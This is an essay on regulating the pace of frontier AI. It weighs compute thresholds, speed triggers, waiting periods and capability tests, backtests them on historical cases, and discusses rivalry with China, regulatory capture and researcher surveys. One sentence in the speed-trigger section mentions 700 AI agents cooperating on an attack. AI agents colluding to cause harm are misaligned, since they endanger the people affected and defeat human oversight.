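Existing laws use cruder measures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither law stops development when a model passes its threshold. The revenue test has even less to do with danger than the computing test. It is meant to spare small companies paperwork, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model from the heaviest duties.

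Fast progress also makes fixed thresholds outdated. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take only about 10²⁵ in two years. If AI tripled the pace, the same model would take about 2 × 10²³, far below either legal limit. Even regulators who reject speed triggers therefore have to measure the speed of progress, or their thresholds will stop covering the models they were written for.

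The rules differ in who could verify them and in what would have to be false for them to be a mistake:

| Rule | Who can check it | The rule is mistaken if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed trigger | The company, or evaluators with its private data | Protective work speeds up as much as AI research does |
| Waiting period | Evaluators inside the company | People learn nothing useful during the wait |
| Perplexity limit | Only the company, until there is a shared test | Dangerous abilities come mostly from later training |
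| Capability threshold | Government agencies or licensed testers | The tests miss the abilities that matter |
| Computing threshold | Regulators, from records of chips and training | Small training runs can produce dangerous models |

### A backtest on four old cases

None of these rules has been in force long enough to judge by its results, but we can ask how a simple speed trigger would have performed in the past. Suppose the trigger goes off when a measure improves as much in twelve months as it would have in ten years at its earlier rate. We count an alarm as correct if serious harm follows within ten years. The alternative is a capability trigger, which goes off when someone shows that a system can do a specified kind of damage, at full scale, to something people actually use.

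| Case | Speed trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | False alarm | Correctly silent |
| SIKE, 2022 | False alarm | Correctly silent |
| MD5, 2004 | Correct alarm | Correct alarm |
| Synthetic sexual imagery, 2017 | Miss | Correct alarm, but no warning time |

AlphaGo and the attack on SIKE would both have set off the speed trigger. Experts had thought AlphaGo's victory was at least a decade away, and the SIKE attack was equivalent to about 170 years of hardware progress. Both would have been false alarms, at least if we leave out AlphaGo's possible influence on Chinese military investment.

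For MD5, the result depends on the date. The 1996 flaw did not break the full hash function, so it would not have set off the speed trigger. The 2004 attack cut the work of finding two inputs with the same fingerprint from about 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2³⁹, as much as 50 years of hardware progress would have, and Flame followed within a decade. But halting research on hash functions wouldn't have removed MD5 from the systems that still used it.

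Synthetic imagery is the worst case for the speed trigger. The harm began before the large improvements in image quality, and even those would not have set off the trigger, because it compares a field with its own past and this field was already moving too fast. In 2018 the best score fell from 27.6 to 18.65 in about three months. Its fall to 7.4 later that year amounted to only about seven months of progress at that rate.

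A looser rule that requires a measure only to double within a year would have covered the 2018 improvement, but still after the first harm. It would also have covered at least 14% of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied (about 16 of 113). Few people would want an emergency review for an advance such as a faster way to build search trees.

The capability trigger does better, with no false alarms and no outright misses, but the comparison is biased in its favor because I wrote its conditions knowing how the four cases turned out, and because the cases were chosen to be instructive. In 2017 it would have given no advance warning, because the first demonstration of the harmful ability was also the first harm. Only a developer who had tested for that use beforehand could have given people time to prepare.

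That is also the best argument for keeping some kind of speed trigger. A capability test finds only what somebody thought to test for, and OpenAI's staff weren't looking for 700 agents that would cooperate on an attack. Unusually fast progress is a reasonable signal that old tests may no longer cover what a new model can do. Two false alarms in four cases is tolerable if the trigger only leads to more tests, since a false alarm then takes a few weeks of work, but it is too many to justify halting a whole field.

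### Rivals who don't slow down

The most common objection is that a country or company that slows down will be overtaken by one that doesn't. A delay of 126 days uses up about half the lead if a rival is eight months behind, and all of it if the rival is four months behind. Davidson's exception for less cautious competitors deals with this for a single company, but the rule may then rarely apply. Every company can find a competitor it considers less careful, and under pressure it may interpret "demonstrably" loosely.

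A law would solve the problem among American companies, because it would bind them all. For China, Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists his proposals, including blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres from China, and protecting models better against theft. A longer lead would give American companies time to be more careful.

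This makes Chinese cooperation harder to get. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run *Global Times* called the September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper has its own interests, but it is right about part of the plan, since Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead. Its criticism applies to the export controls and wouldn't apply to a waiting period that bound both countries equally. China would still need a way to check that American companies were complying, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei relies on at home would be much harder to accept from a foreign power.

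President Trump refuses to slow development, but companies can still act alone and American states can still pass laws. That is one reason Amodei opposes a federal law that would override state laws. Trump's refusal does block the antitrust exemption that companies would need to agree on a common pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it but argues that one company breaking a voluntary promise is enough to put the public at risk.

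### Self-interest

Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping regulation to hold back competitors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes sceptics who see such warnings as business strategy. Tech Trenches adds that the six-week delay made headlines eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the price rose about 7% that morning. It concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

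A proposal can serve its author and still be good, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule would burden. A waiting period that applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones would be a poor way to suppress competition, because it slows the leaders most and lets everyone else catch up. Compulsory audits and risk assessments are more suspect, because a large company can afford them much more easily than a small one. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, also doubts the charge of regulatory capture, on the grounds that capture tends to happen slowly and behind closed doors.

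A related worry is that companies would comply with the rules only on paper. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but can't see how to write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another for its own use. He also thinks the promise to give evaluators the same access as employees has already weakened, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. The speed limits depend on that access, since only someone inside the company can see which model is doing which work.

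### Too slow or not slow enough

Slowing AI also postpones whatever good it would do. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. By the same calculation as for a year's delay, a delay of 126 days would lead to at most about 21 million deaths, and the risk of extinction would have to fall by more than about 0.3 percentage points to make up for them. No one knows whether four months of extra safety research could reduce the risk that much, but the hope isn't absurd for someone who puts the risk at 10% or more. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject the delay on these grounds, however well it is run.

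Others think pacing is far too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Their position doesn't depend on speed, because if superintelligence can't be controlled, developing it slowly only postpones the disaster. Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. Mowshowitz complains that this doesn't answer the most informative question, which is whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Only the first two reasons would still apply in that case.

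### What AI researchers want

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
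| The current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress (38%) than slower (35%), so the survey does not show that the field as a whole wants to slow down or speed up. People who publish on AI may also be more enthusiastic about it than other well-informed people, since they chose to work on it.

The researchers answered in 2023, so "the current speed" meant that year's speed. About 62% of them wanted progress to be no faster than that. If the pace has risen as much as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, some who were content in 2023 would now have to ask for a slowdown to get the pace they preferred. Others may have changed their minds in either direction after seeing newer models, and we would need a new survey to find out how many.
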